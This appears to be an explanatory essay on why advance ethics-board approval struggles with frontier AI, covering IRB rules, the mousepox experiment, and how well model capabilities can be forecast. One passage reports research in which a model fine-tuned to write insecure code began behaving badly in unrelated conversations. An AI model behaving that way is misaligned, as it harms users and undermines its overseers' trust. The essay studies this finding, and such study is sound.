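# Limits of advance protocol review for AI capabilities that emerge unpredictably

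## How ethics boards approve a plan before work begins

In advance protocol review, a committee approves or refuses a research plan before the research starts. Institutions that study people use this review to protect those people from harm. The written plan, called the protocol, describes what the researchers will do, to whom, and with what risks and safeguards. In the United States the committee is called an institutional review board (IRB). Many other countries call it a research ethics committee.

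Most of the rules that ethics boards apply were written after abuses. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) lists the crimes that Nazi and Japanese officials committed in the name of research, Henry Beecher's 1966 article on medical experiments that put patients at undue risk, and the Tuskegee study, in which researchers watched syphilis progress in poor Black men for 40 years with no outside evaluation. In 1991, US federal agencies adopted a shared regulation known as the Common Rule. Its core is Part 46 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (45 CFR 46), and eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) contains the version in force in June 2026.

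### What a board receives and decides

A protocol gives the purpose of the study, the reason for choosing its subjects, what the researchers will do with them, how they will obtain consent, and how they will store, share and protect the data. The board also gets the study's working materials. At the NIH, the main US funder of medical research, those include questionnaires, interview scripts and the diaries that subjects fill in. For a drug trial, the board usually also gets an investigator's brochure, which summarises earlier results in animals and people. According to the FDA's *Institutional Review Boards Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), guidance from the US drug regulator, a board cannot adequately evaluate the risks without those results.

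The federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) oversees IRBs. Under its *Reviewing and Reporting Unanticipated Problems Involving Risks to Subjects or Others* (2007), a board should know the type, probability and expected severity of the harms that the procedures may cause. The board therefore works from a forecast, which in medicine is based largely on what has already happened to other subjects.

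An IRB has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. It can approve a study, demand changes or refuse. Some categories of study are exempt, and one experienced member can do an expedited review of certain others if the risk is "minimal", meaning no greater than that of daily life or a routine medical examination. That reviewer can approve a study, but only the full board can refuse one.

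The approval criteria are in section 46.111. Before approving a study, the board must find that:

- the researchers minimise risks to subjects, through sound design and, where appropriate, by using procedures that the subjects would undergo anyway;
- the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to any expected benefits to them and to the importance of the knowledge that the study may produce;
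- the selection of subjects is equitable;
- the researchers will seek and document informed consent, unless the board has grounds to waive it;
- the plan provides, where appropriate, for monitoring the data to keep subjects safe;
- the plan protects, where appropriate, the subjects' privacy and the confidentiality of their data.

Studies of people who are vulnerable to pressure, such as children and prisoners, need additional safeguards.

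The second criterion includes a restriction that is important for AI. In weighing risks, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained" in the research, and the rule gives effects on public policy as an example. The restriction covers only harm that follows when somebody later puts the findings to use. The board should still count delayed risks to subjects, such as a trial drug damaging a volunteer's liver ten years later.

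PRIM&R's *AI and the “downstream” risks of research*, from an association of research-ethics professionals, illustrates this with a 2017 study in which researchers claimed to have built an algorithm that recognised sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Critics worried that governments that persecute gay people might use it. Those governments would be applying knowledge gained in the research to people who had never been in the study, so the danger is among the risks excluded from review.

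A board may count the importance of the knowledge a study could produce, which can benefit everybody, but not the harm that the same knowledge could do to everybody. There is presumably a decent reason for this exclusion, since a small university committee is badly placed to judge what society will do with a finding and might block studies because it dislikes the likely results. SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), advice from a committee that counsels the US health secretary, criticizes the exclusion for AI in particular, because the most important harms from AI research fall on groups. The committee expected most IRBs to read the clause as ruling out protection against group harms such as profiling. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, by Resnik, Hosseini and Cobb, reports a growing view among researchers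 and bioethicists that the clause restricts boards unnecessarily.

### What approval covers

Approval permits researchers to carry out a study at an institution, within the constraints set by the board and other rules. The institution's officials can still block an approved study, but they cannot go ahead with one that the board has not approved.

Researchers who want to depart from the approved plan need an amendment. They must report the proposed change promptly and keep to the plan until the board agrees, except where subjects face an apparent immediate hazard. One experienced reviewer can approve a minor change. Only a change in what the researchers intend to do requires an amendment, so a surprising result obtained by following the plan exactly does not.

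Researchers must promptly report any "unanticipated problem involving risks to subjects or others", which OHRP defines by three tests. The event must be unexpected in its nature, severity or frequency, given the procedures in the protocol and the people in the study. Liver failure in a healthy volunteer, for instance, is unexpected if the study documents mentioned only raised liver enzymes. The event must also be related, or possibly related, to taking part, and it must suggest that the research puts subjects or other people at greater risk than anyone had recognised. Most adverse events fail at least one of these tests, usually because researchers had predicted them in the protocol.

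OHRP recommends that researchers report an unanticipated problem to the board within two weeks of learning of it, or within one week if it is a serious medical event. The board can then require new safeguards or a revised consent form. It can also suspend or end its approval of research that has caused unexpected serious harm to subjects. The reporting duty covers risks to "others", but the approval criteria mention only risks to subjects.

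The ethics board does not normally monitor a study while it runs. OHRP generally considers it the wrong body for that job, and the FDA does not expect boards to observe studies routinely. In a risky trial, a data and safety monitoring board may do this instead. This independent group sees the results as they accumulate and can recommend stopping. The protocol may also contain a stopping rule, a condition fixed in advance under which the trial must halt.

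### Advance, continuing and staged review

Suppose that researchers want to test a new sleeping pill on 60 volunteers at three doses, low, medium and high, over two years.

Under advance review alone, the board approves the plan for all three doses and has no further scheduled role. Under continuing review, the board also approves all three doses at the start, but it re-examines the work at set intervals, such as a year, or after a reported event, such as a volunteer collapsing. Under staged review, the board approves one stage at a time. It first approves only the low dose, for 20 volunteers, then makes a new decision about the medium dose based on what happened to them. The decision point between two stages is a gate, where the board can refuse, change or approve the next stage.

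With continuing review, some volunteers may already be taking the high dose when the board looks at the trial. Staged review prevents this because nobody can take the high dose until the board has seen the results from the lower doses and agreed.

US rules require periodic review of some studies and separate approval for later stages of others. A study that went to the full institutional review board gets continuing review at least once a year while it is active. Under the revised Common Rule, which took effect in 2018, continuing review is no longer required for research eligible for expedited review or for studies with only data analysis or routine clinical follow-up left, unless the board decides otherwise. HHS, the US health department, still recommends yearly review for some of these studies because it lets a board weigh risks and benefits using current information. An agency may also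 fund a project in which the use of human subjects depends on finishing animal studies or purifying a compound, but no person may take part until a board has approved that portion of the work.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Its developer builds it in stages, which overlap in practice.

Pre-training is the first and largest phase. The developer feeds a neural network a huge amount of text and other data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until it predicts the data well. Nobody has to label the data by hand. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and skills. People write or rate sample answers, or a program checks answers automatically, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers like those that scored well. *Science in the Era of ChatGPT,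 Large Language Models and Generative AI* (Pournaras, 2023) describes ChatGPT as the product of this sequence.

During and after training, testers run capability evaluations, in which they try to bring out what the model can do, including harmful things. In internal deployment, which comes next, the company's own staff use the model, often before the public hears of it. The company then releases the model to customers or, with some models, lets anyone download a copy. After release, developers commonly keep adjusting the model and connecting it to new tools.

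Very little AI development goes before an institutional review board. The Common Rule covers research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so it generally doesn't apply to a company training a commercial model with its own money. FDA rules apply regardless of who funds the research, but only to research on products the agency regulates, such as drugs and medical devices.

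Federal funding would make little difference, because the rule also requires a human subject. A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information by interacting with the person, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. Publicly available information is exempt, and that covers much of the text used in pre-training. SACHRP concluded that only a subset of AI studies would need review under the current reading of the rule, and that those would probably count as minimal risk and qualify for expedited review, very likely with a waiver of consent. Testing a model by itself involves no human subject, but a study that gives volunteers a model and measures its effect on their decisions or mood does. The people who rate answers in post-training are a less clear case, because the developer deals with them directly but wants their opinion of the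 answers, not information about them.

Some people think the boundary is in the wrong place. Pournaras suggests that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT can itself be seen as research aimed at collecting user feedback. SACHRP argued that building an AI tool for use beyond its original data resembles developing a diagnostic test and deserves the same degree of oversight. (SACHRP (2022) labels its documents as advisory, so they do not bind the health department.) The University of Washington has widened its reading of "human subject" so that its IRB now reviews some AI research on de-identified data. Broader readings like these would bring more activities before boards, but the boards would still apply section 46.111, including its instruction about long-range effects.

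Another option is to create a new kind of board. Jordan proposes a review committee for AI research, modelled mainly on the committees that oversee recombinant DNA research, with closer scrutiny for riskier projects. The designers of such a committee could drop the long-range effects clause and define its jurisdiction as broadly as they liked. They would still have to decide when the committee reviews a project and what information it has at that point.

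### The argument against relying on advance review

Suppose, then, that a board has authority over a frontier model and receives a protocol before pre-training starts. The argument that approval cannot do the job has three premises:

1. A board can protect people only from outcomes that the plan lets it consider.
2. The plan for a frontier model does not settle what the model will be able to do.
3. Important harms depend on capabilities or conditions of use that appear after approval.

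So approving the plan cannot by itself protect people against those harms. A fourth premise turns this into a case for a remedy:

4. Repeated review would see the harms in time to act.

So repeated review would close the gap.

Premise 1 would apply to any board, including one reviewing a drug trial. It covers both what the protocol contains and what the rules allow a board to take into account. Premise 2 is about AI. The claim is that someone could know the data, computing power, training methods and intended tests stated in a plan and still not know what the finished model can do. The clearest cases would be emergent capabilities, which are abilities that appear in larger or later models and that nobody predicted by extending the results of smaller or earlier ones. Premise 3 connects those unknowns to injury. It also includes harms that need no new ability, only a use the developer did not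 have in mind or more users than any test could simulate.

The words "by itself" limit the first conclusion, because a protocol can contain a stopping rule or a duty to monitor, and these might work against a danger that nobody has identified. Premise 4 is independent of the other three, so a person could accept that advance approval fails and still doubt that further review would help. For the premise to hold, a review has to happen after the danger becomes detectable and before the harm is done, the reviewers have to recognise the danger, and somebody has to have the power to stop the work. The premise also groups continuing and staged review as one remedy, although, as with the sleeping pill, one of them might come in time and the other too late.

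## Unforeseen and unforeseeable risks, and how well reviewers anticipate

Premise 1 is that a board can protect people only from outcomes that the plan lets it consider. How much this limits the board depends on what a well-informed reader could predict from the plan. If the board missed a harm that someone else could have foreseen, it can fix the problem by changing its membership, but if nobody could have foreseen the harm, even a better board would have approved the same plan.

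### Four cases

In the sleeping-pill trial, the board might face any of four situations:

- A known harm with a known probability. Trials of similar pills have given one volunteer in twenty a headache, say, so the board can put a figure on the harm and weigh it against the benefit.
- A known harm whose probability is unknown. Sedatives can slow a person's breathing, but nobody has yet given this one to people with mild asthma. The board can name the harm and demand precautions, though it can only guess how often the harm will occur.
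- A foreseeable class of harm whose instance is not foreseeable. New drugs sometimes injure an organ that gave no trouble in animal tests. The board can expect that something of this type may happen without knowing which organ, in whom or at what dose.
- A harm nobody has imagined. No one can give an example in advance, because to describe the harm is to imagine it.

The board can ask specific questions about any harm except one that nobody has imagined. Even then, it can require a safeguard that doesn't depend on predicting the harm, such as a stopping rule. Harms also move from one category to another as people learn more. For example, researchers may only be guessing that a new type of drug could damage the liver before the first trial, but may know how often it does so after the tenth.

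A harm that nobody foresaw may still have been foreseeable. Calling it unforeseeable is a much stronger claim than saying that certain people did not foresee it, because the claim covers every result already in print and every expert the board might have consulted. Hindsight makes this claim hard to test, since an obscure paper looks like a clear warning once the harm has happened.

Whether a harm counts as foreseeable also depends on how detailed the prediction had to be. Almost any harm counts if a vague warning is enough, because someone has usually said that something might go wrong, and almost none does if the warning had to be fully detailed. A fairer test is whether anyone could have used what people knew before approval to describe the outcome well enough to give the board a reason to decide differently.

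### The mousepox experiment

An Australian virus experiment published in 2001 is a useful test because people usually describe it as an accident. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* calls it the most widely cited example of life-science research that people could also use to do harm.

In *Designer Bugs*, Cohen (2002) traces the project to 1988, when the virologist Ron Jackson began looking for a virus that would sterilise pest animals. Mice overrun parts of Australia about every four years, and each plague costs the grain industry roughly $75 million. By January 1998, Jackson and the immunologist Ian Ramshaw had a modified mousepox virus that sterilised 70% of the females in one strain of mice but failed in two other strains. They altered the virus again, hoping to hold back the animals' defences long enough for the contraceptive to work.

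Jackson and his colleagues gave the new version of the virus to ten mice of a strain that normally survives even the deadliest known mousepox. All ten were dead by the end of the month. In November the researchers found that the virus also killed 60% of mice they had vaccinated against mousepox. Mousepox does not harm people, but it is closely related to the smallpox virus, and vaccination is the main defence against smallpox. The researchers saw straight away that somebody might try the same thing with smallpox.

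The work involved no human subjects, so an IRB had no reason to see it, but other committees reviewed it in advance. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, the biosafety committee of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, examined the risks to people and the environment, and the researchers then applied to a government committee on genetic manipulation for final approval. The researchers had pointed out that the altered virus might suppress the immune system and kill the mice, but said this was unlikely because mice in earlier tests had been genetically resistant. By Jackson's account, neither committee raised anything beyond routine containment.

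The deaths of the resistant mice were therefore a known harm of unknown probability. The researchers named the possibility but guessed that it was remote. Their reason looks weak even without hindsight, because they were relying on the defences that the alteration was meant to weaken. A sceptical immunologist on either committee could have pointed this out.

Jackson has said that four earlier papers on pox viruses with the same kind of alteration described greater lethality in myxoma virus, which infects rabbits. The Federation of American Scientists adds that the journal that published the mousepox results had printed similar papers in 1996 and 1998, so nobody expected trouble over publication. However, Jackson was talking about what came before his own paper in 2001, three years after the first mice died. Only papers published before the committees approved the work could have warned them,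 which includes the 1996 paper but almost certainly not the 1998 one.

Even someone who had read the 1996 paper might not have expected the whole result. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* treats the deaths of naturally resistant and recently immunised mice as the most surprising part. Someone who knew that a similar change had made a rabbit virus deadlier could reasonably have expected a deadlier mousepox, but expecting it to defeat a vaccine required a further inference. The vaccine failure was therefore probably an unforeseen instance of a foreseeable class of harm.

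Experts had already described, in general terms, the danger to people. In 1997 the biophysicist Steven Block led a study for JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the US government on national security. It covered how genetic engineering might produce germs that are more contagious, deadlier and better at evading vaccines. Block told Cohen that critics had dismissed this as too futuristic to spend time on. The study appeared in a book only in 1999, too late for the Australian committees, but people who thought about weapons could clearly have come up with the idea. According to Jackson, the committees never asked what a lethal result would mean outside the laboratory.

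Reviewers who asked about this risk might still have approved the experiment. Once they had the results, Jackson and Ramshaw consulted colleagues and two authorities on smallpox, Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, who understood the implications and saw no reason to suppress the findings. The Australian government found no breach of the treaty that bans biological weapons and did not object either. Since people who knew the outcome accepted its publication, a committee that only feared it would probably have let the experiment go ahead, perhaps with an agreement about whom to notify if the mice died.

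### Why drug approval is a poor model for frontier AI

The mousepox committees could draw on a few related experiments. Drug regulators can draw on decades of them, and Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that drug approval depends on this. They discuss a system in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. A board reviewing a protocol must decide before there are any results. If even the regulator has trouble foreseeing risks, the board should have at least as much trouble.

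Regulators mostly know which harms to look for in a new drug, even though it could in principle do almost anything to the body. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have standard ways to measure liver damage and know how often it leads to a transplant or death. A subfield of cancer medicine studies the harm that treatments do to the heart. Trials also enrol enough people for statisticians to estimate how often each harm occurs. Carpenter and Ezell allow that regulators miss some risks, but the typical drug harm is a known one with a known probability.

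They doubt that frontier AI is like this, for several reasons. One is Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 described situations in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. Nobody knows yet whether regulators could assign useful probabilities to AI harms, because a model's effects depend on the complicated settings in which people use it. If regulators cannot, the probability of even familiar AI harms would be unknown.

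Carpenter and Ezell see a worse difficulty in the possibility that some AI harms may be hard to imagine at all. More capable models may create new ways to cause harm. People also tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen, a habit the writer Nassim Taleb named the Lucretius problem.

Testing is of limited help because testers look for problems they have already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, with the stress tests that financial regulators run on banks and lenders. Regulators ran such tests before the 2008 crisis, but not with a severe enough fall in house prices. The comparison supports Carpenter and Ezell's point about testers, but it is not an example of an unforeseeable harm, because falling house prices were a familiar risk and a more pessimistic examiner could have tested a larger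 fall.

Regulators can also pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all take the same pill. But AI developers and their customers keep retraining models and connecting them to other software. Either change can alter the risks, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next.

Carpenter and Ezell say that none of this proves approval impossible. Drug regulators also started with less knowledge than they have now. A 1906 US law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but review before sale began only in the 1930s, and manufacturers did not have to prove that a drug works until 1962. By 2024, AI researchers were already compiling lists of risks and building tests for them. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning slowly is a problem because the most severe harms may create a situation that is hard to escape.

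They also warn against the opposite mistake, where a regulator imposes the strictest possible rule just because someone can imagine the end of the world. A board that rejected every plan for which it could imagine a catastrophe would approve very little and still miss the catastrophes nobody had imagined.

### What reviewers notice when asked to look

All this concerns what reviewers could know. There is also some evidence on how they do in practice, mostly from universities and academic conferences.

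Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review looks for the harms to society that section 46.111 excludes from IRB review. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes its first year, when it handled 41 proposals. Applicants to a university AI funding programme write a statement, often about a page long, on the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and on how they will address those risks. At least two academic panellists read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. The programme releases no money until the panel has finished. The panel asked for a further response on all six large proposals and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project.

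One team wanted to develop sensors that detect stress at work. The researchers recognized that an oppressive employer or government might use the technology to watch people, but they offered little beyond a promise to take privacy seriously. After a meeting and more correspondence, they agreed that every paper from the project would explain the privacy protections and why they matter. The panel accepted this, although explaining the protections in papers does not prevent an employer or government from misusing the sensors.

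On 26 of the 35 small proposals, panellists raised an ethical issue that the researchers had not mentioned. They most often raised harms to particular groups, such as people too poor to use a tool, followed by malicious use and the failure to involve the people affected. Outside readers therefore often notice issues that researchers leave out, and many omissions in a research plan could have been foreseen. However, these are familiar kinds of harm, and the evaluation came too early to show which of them would occur or what the panel had missed.

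Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects responded to the survey, and 58% of responses indicated that the process had influenced the design of the research. All were willing to go through it again. But the 58% is self-reported, with no record of what the researchers would have done otherwise, and a few had applied to the programme because it included ethics review. Bernstein and colleagues also arranged interviews with 16 of the researchers, four of whom could name a concrete change. One of those teams had rebuilt its main research question around privacy. Six more researchers expected the process to influence their work later. Another said the panel's advice about data collection might have changed the project, but the team had already collected the data.

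The researchers also wanted help weighing the risks, which the panel had not given. One medical researcher complained that the review raised ethical concerns without showing how big they were or whether the benefits outweighed them. The panellists had named harms but given no probabilities, which is the gap that Carpenter and Ezell describe.

AI conferences have tried making researchers predict the harms themselves. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, began to require a statement of each paper's possible good and bad effects on society. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that several referees complained on social media about the quality of the statements. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) briefly summarises later studies, which found that discussion of harms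 and limitations varied. NeurIPS did not reject papers solely because of their statements, but reviewers could flag papers for ethical concerns. Ethics advisers looked at 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

An older experiment, described by Prunkl and colleagues, suggests why many authors struggle. A British funding body asked nanoscience researchers to list any environmental, health or social risks of their proposed work. Very few applicants addressed environmental effects, and none addressed future effects on society. Most wrote about fairly minor matters such as laboratory safety, and said afterwards that they had lacked guidance and felt out of their depth. The applicants who dealt with larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines.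 Researchers seem to fall back on the risks they know from their own work. At Stanford, several applicants who were supposed to discuss risks to society wrote about risks to the participants in their own studies.

### Whether anyone acts on the warning

Anticipating a risk does no good if researchers don't change their work in response. Nishi and colleagues studied this at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large AI conference, which publishes its submissions and reviews. They found 2,498 submissions that a reviewer had flagged for ethics review. Of these, 1,857 were withdrawn or rejected, and the team traced later versions of 446 of them.

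The team then compared each new version with the old one. In 217 cases it found no visible change related to the concern. In 153 the authors had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a paragraph on limitations. They had changed the methods or procedures in question in only 76 cases (17%), for example by obtaining consent, removing names from data or adding safety tests. In the review histories it read closely, the team also found authors who made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection.

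This is better evidence than a survey because it records what researchers did, but it is still imperfect. If researchers abandoned a project because of a flag, it would be missing from the count, and flags would look less effective than they are. An apparent response to a flag may also have had another cause. Not all of the 83% who changed no method were ignoring a good warning. Usually only one of three to five reviewers had raised the concern, some flags were presumably mistaken, and in six of the 25 cases the team examined in depth, the relevant practice was already in place.

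Timing probably explains much of the result. By the time reviewers see a conference paper, the authors have usually collected the data and run most of the experiments, so the method is hard to change. Stanford's panel reads proposals before the work is funded and can delay the funding. Even so, four of the 16 interviewees could name a change, a share closer to the ICLR figure than to the survey's 58%. The Stanford interviews and the ICLR figure measure things too different for a proper comparison, but both suggest that a warning alone often fails to change a project.

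### A result that AI researchers did not expect

A thoughtful outsider could name the harms on the Stanford list. Emergent misalignment is harder to anticipate. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that after they further trained a language model on the narrow task of writing insecure code, it began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. "Emergent" here refers to the spread of bad behaviour from one task to others, not to a new ability in a larger model.

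Even with a protocol that described the training data completely, a review board could have read every line of the data without learning that the model would misbehave elsewhere. An expert adviser might not have helped. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Evans said he knew of no theory or argument that had predicted the result. His team had also run what he called "a little survey", which asked people whether they could predict the result without revealing that the team had already found it, and the respondents did not expect it.

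It is unclear from Evans's description whether the team asked an open question about what the model would do, or described the bad behaviour and asked how likely it was. Only the open question could reveal that respondents had never thought of the outcome. If the team described the behaviour, then respondents who answered wrongly had considered it and thought it improbable, much as Jackson and Ramshaw did with the dead mice. The survey was also small and concerned one result, chosen because it was surprising, so it cannot give a general rate at which experts fail.

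The size of the surprise is also debatable. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a small model that seemed to become misaligned after training on several ordinary, harmless datasets. After reading the answers themselves, the researchers concluded that the usual scoring method overstates the problem by counting several types of answer that do not really show it. Their criticism concerns how often the behaviour occurs and does not make the original result any more predictable.

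### What better expertise could mend

Some of these failures come from having the wrong reviewers. An immunologist could have questioned the reasoning about resistant mice, and someone worried about weapons could have asked about smallpox. The nanoscience applicants did better when they had colleagues from other fields. This suggests that AI plans should have at least one reviewer who knows the technology and another who knows the people it may affect, as at Stanford. The Stanford researchers also wanted examples and more specific questions, which are easier to provide than another reviewer.

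Expertise would help less when the probability of harm is unknown. A liver specialist can put a number on a drug's risk because thousands of people have taken similar drugs and researchers have counted the injuries. An AI specialist has no comparable record, and adding more specialists to the board does not create one. More specialists may even make the board too confident if they share the same experience and assume that nothing outside it can happen. Forecasts based on the results of smaller models might supply part of the missing evidence by predicting what a model can do, but a board also needs to know how people will use it.

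Expertise also wouldn't help much where reviewers lack the authority to act on what they foresee. An IRB member who foresees harm from the later use of a finding still has to leave that harm out of the decision. Conference reviewers can correctly identify a danger but lose all influence over the paper once they reject it. Giving reviewers an earlier say and a wider remit would address these failures even if their predictions didn't improve.

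Premise 1 is strongest for the remaining results, those that leading researchers do not expect, because the board cannot hire anyone who would know to look for them. But the period of complete ignorance can be short. A board that approved a narrow training experiment in 2024 had little reason to ask whether it would change the model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, but since 2025 any competent reviewer has had reason to ask and can require a test for it.

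## Whether capabilities can be predicted before training

Premise 2 is that the plan for a frontier model does not establish what the model will be able to do. Emergent misalignment is only one example supporting this, so a fairer test is to examine what researchers can forecast from a plan and how accurate their forecasts have been.

Before training starts, a board might ask for a forecast of:

- the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text;
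- its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests with known answers;
- whether it will have a specific dangerous skill, such as breaking into a company's network;
- how much harm it will do once people are using it.

Researchers can forecast a model's loss fairly well and can sometimes forecast its benchmark scores. They are much worse at forecasting dangerous skills and harm, which the board most needs to know about.

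### Forecasting loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. The average loss over a large body of text is the model's pre-training loss, and lower is better. Researchers also express this loss as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. For example, a model that always gave the correct token and three others a probability of 1/4 each would have a perplexity of 4.

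Loss falls in a regular way as models grow and train on more data. Researchers describe the pattern with a scaling law, usually of this form:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the loss that would remain however large *N* and *D* became. Researchers train a set of small models, choose the constants that best fit the results, and put in the *N* and *D* of the model they want to build to forecast its loss. A protocol would normally state both numbers, so a board could ask for this forecast.

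A good forecast takes more than fitting the formula to small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a 268-million-parameter model. The result depended on how thoroughly they tuned the small models' training settings, such as the learning rate. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law. With 64, a law appeared but predicted poorly, and only with 256 was it accurate. Even then, it worked only over about a tenfold increase in size. Beyond that, laws fitted to separate samples of runs diverged.

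Frontier developers can afford larger test models, so their loss forecasts are presumably better. But a board would still learn little about dangerous skills from a perfect loss forecast, because loss is an average over every kind of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 comes from code that attacks other software. If the model's loss on that code fell by 1.0, a huge improvement, the overall average would fall by only 0.0001.

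### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, including some arithmetic problems, on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent, arguing that nobody could have predicted them from the smaller models' results. This is roughly the strongest form of premise 2.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is 50 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^50.

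| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens out of 50 | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10 | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 7.7% |
| 0.98 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 61% |

For 50-token answers with independent errors, a modest increase in per-token accuracy from 0.90 to 0.98 makes fully correct answers about 70 times as common. On a test of 100 questions, models at 0.80 and 0.90 would most likely both score zero, while a model at 0.98 would score about 36. A plot of the test scores would show an ability appearing suddenly, even though the average number of wrong tokens per answer fell steadily from 10 to 5 to 1.

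So a smooth improvement can look like a jump. A board could predict the jump only if somebody had measured per-token accuracy on that task in smaller models before the board met. People would measure this only if they already thought the task was worth testing.

The forecast would also have to be very precise. If researchers expect a per-token accuracy of 0.98, give or take 0.01, the share of fully correct answers could be anywhere from 22% to 61%.

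The board would also need to know which score matters. For some dangers, it is the strict score that counts only fully correct answers. An attack program with one wrong token may well fail to run, so a jump in the rate of fully correct programs is a real jump in danger, even if the underlying curve is smooth. But an attacker who can check whether a program works can also keep trying. At a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, 100 independent attempts give about a 40% chance of at least one success, even though the same model would look almost useless on a test that allows one attempt.

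Later research partly supports both sides. Lourie and colleagues reviewed this literature and concluded that better scoring removes only some of the irregularity. They cite earlier work led by Lourie in which as few as 39% of benchmark tasks improved reliably with scale.

### Forecasting a particular skill

Some of the remaining irregularity is luck. Training starts from random parameter values, which are determined by a number called the seed. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open models, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size that differed in their seed. They used existing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training, to find when the model in each run first solved a simple task such as continuing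 a repeated list of numbers.

Some of the smaller models learned to do this, and others of the same size never did. Those that learned it did so suddenly and at different points in training. The jump in skill coincided with changes in the model's attention heads, the components that let it draw on earlier parts of the text. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the checkpoint just before it, the earlier checkpoint gained most of the skill.

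This makes it hard for a board to judge a model's skills from the protocol, because two runs with the same protocol can produce models with different skills. A protocol could state the seed, but nobody knows how to predict a seed's effect without doing the run. The seed seems to matter less as models grow, since all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned the repetition task. But it might still affect whether a large model learns harder skills that it is barely able to learn. Experiments that stop at 410 million parameters can't settle this, since some open models now have about a trillion.

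It may be possible to predict during a training run when a skill will appear, even if nobody can do so beforehand. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this with induction, the ability to recognize that a sequence has occurred before and continue it the same way. Models usually develop an attention head that attends to the previous token before they develop induction, so this head can serve as a warning. Howe trained 30 tiny two-layer models that differed only in their seed. The order in which they developed the head almost perfectly matched the order in which they developed induction (a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is perfect). The head typically appeared 975 steps before induction, or about 15% of the training run.

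Howe then publicly recorded the forecasting rule before training new models, which made it hard to adjust the rule afterwards to fit the results. The forecast interval contained the true time for all 10 models with a wider design and for 9 of the 10 trained on a different artificial language.

Howe also looked for cases where the rule fails and found two. In the first, changing the learning rate or the batch size (the amount of data per training step) more than doubled the gap between the warning and the skill. A proportional rule, in which induction appears at about 1.19 times the training step at which the warning appears, still held under these changes and then passed a test on five new models. The second case was an artificial language in which the warning head was useful for its own sake. There, the warning appeared in all ten models that Howe had prevented from learning induction. Requiring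 a change in behaviour as well as the warning head removed these false alarms.

The pre-registration makes this unusually strong evidence, but for a narrow claim. Howe says it does not establish that the method works on frontier models. Researchers don't know the warning signs for most dangerous skills, and a frontier developer has one very large run, with no comparison runs in which it has blocked the skill. The forecast also comes after training has started, so it would be useful at a decision point partway through training but would not be available to a board deciding on the protocol.

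### Forecasting test scores

Other researchers have looked for a better measure than loss to extrapolate. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave models worked solutions to problems and measured how well they predicted each token. This puts into practice the advice to look for a measure that improves smoothly even when test scores jump. A model that can't solve a problem by itself may still assign high probability to the right steps, so the method can reveal progress while the model's test score is still zero.

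Patel and colleagues tested the method on 18 models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, using six hard tests of mathematics, science and programming. A combination of its measurements ranked the models similarly to their real scores, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss. This is compatible with the finding Lourie and colleagues rely on, that models with equal loss have equal abilities, because that finding applies only to models trained on the same data. Patel's 18 models came from six families with different training data, and frontier developers also change their data from one model to the next.

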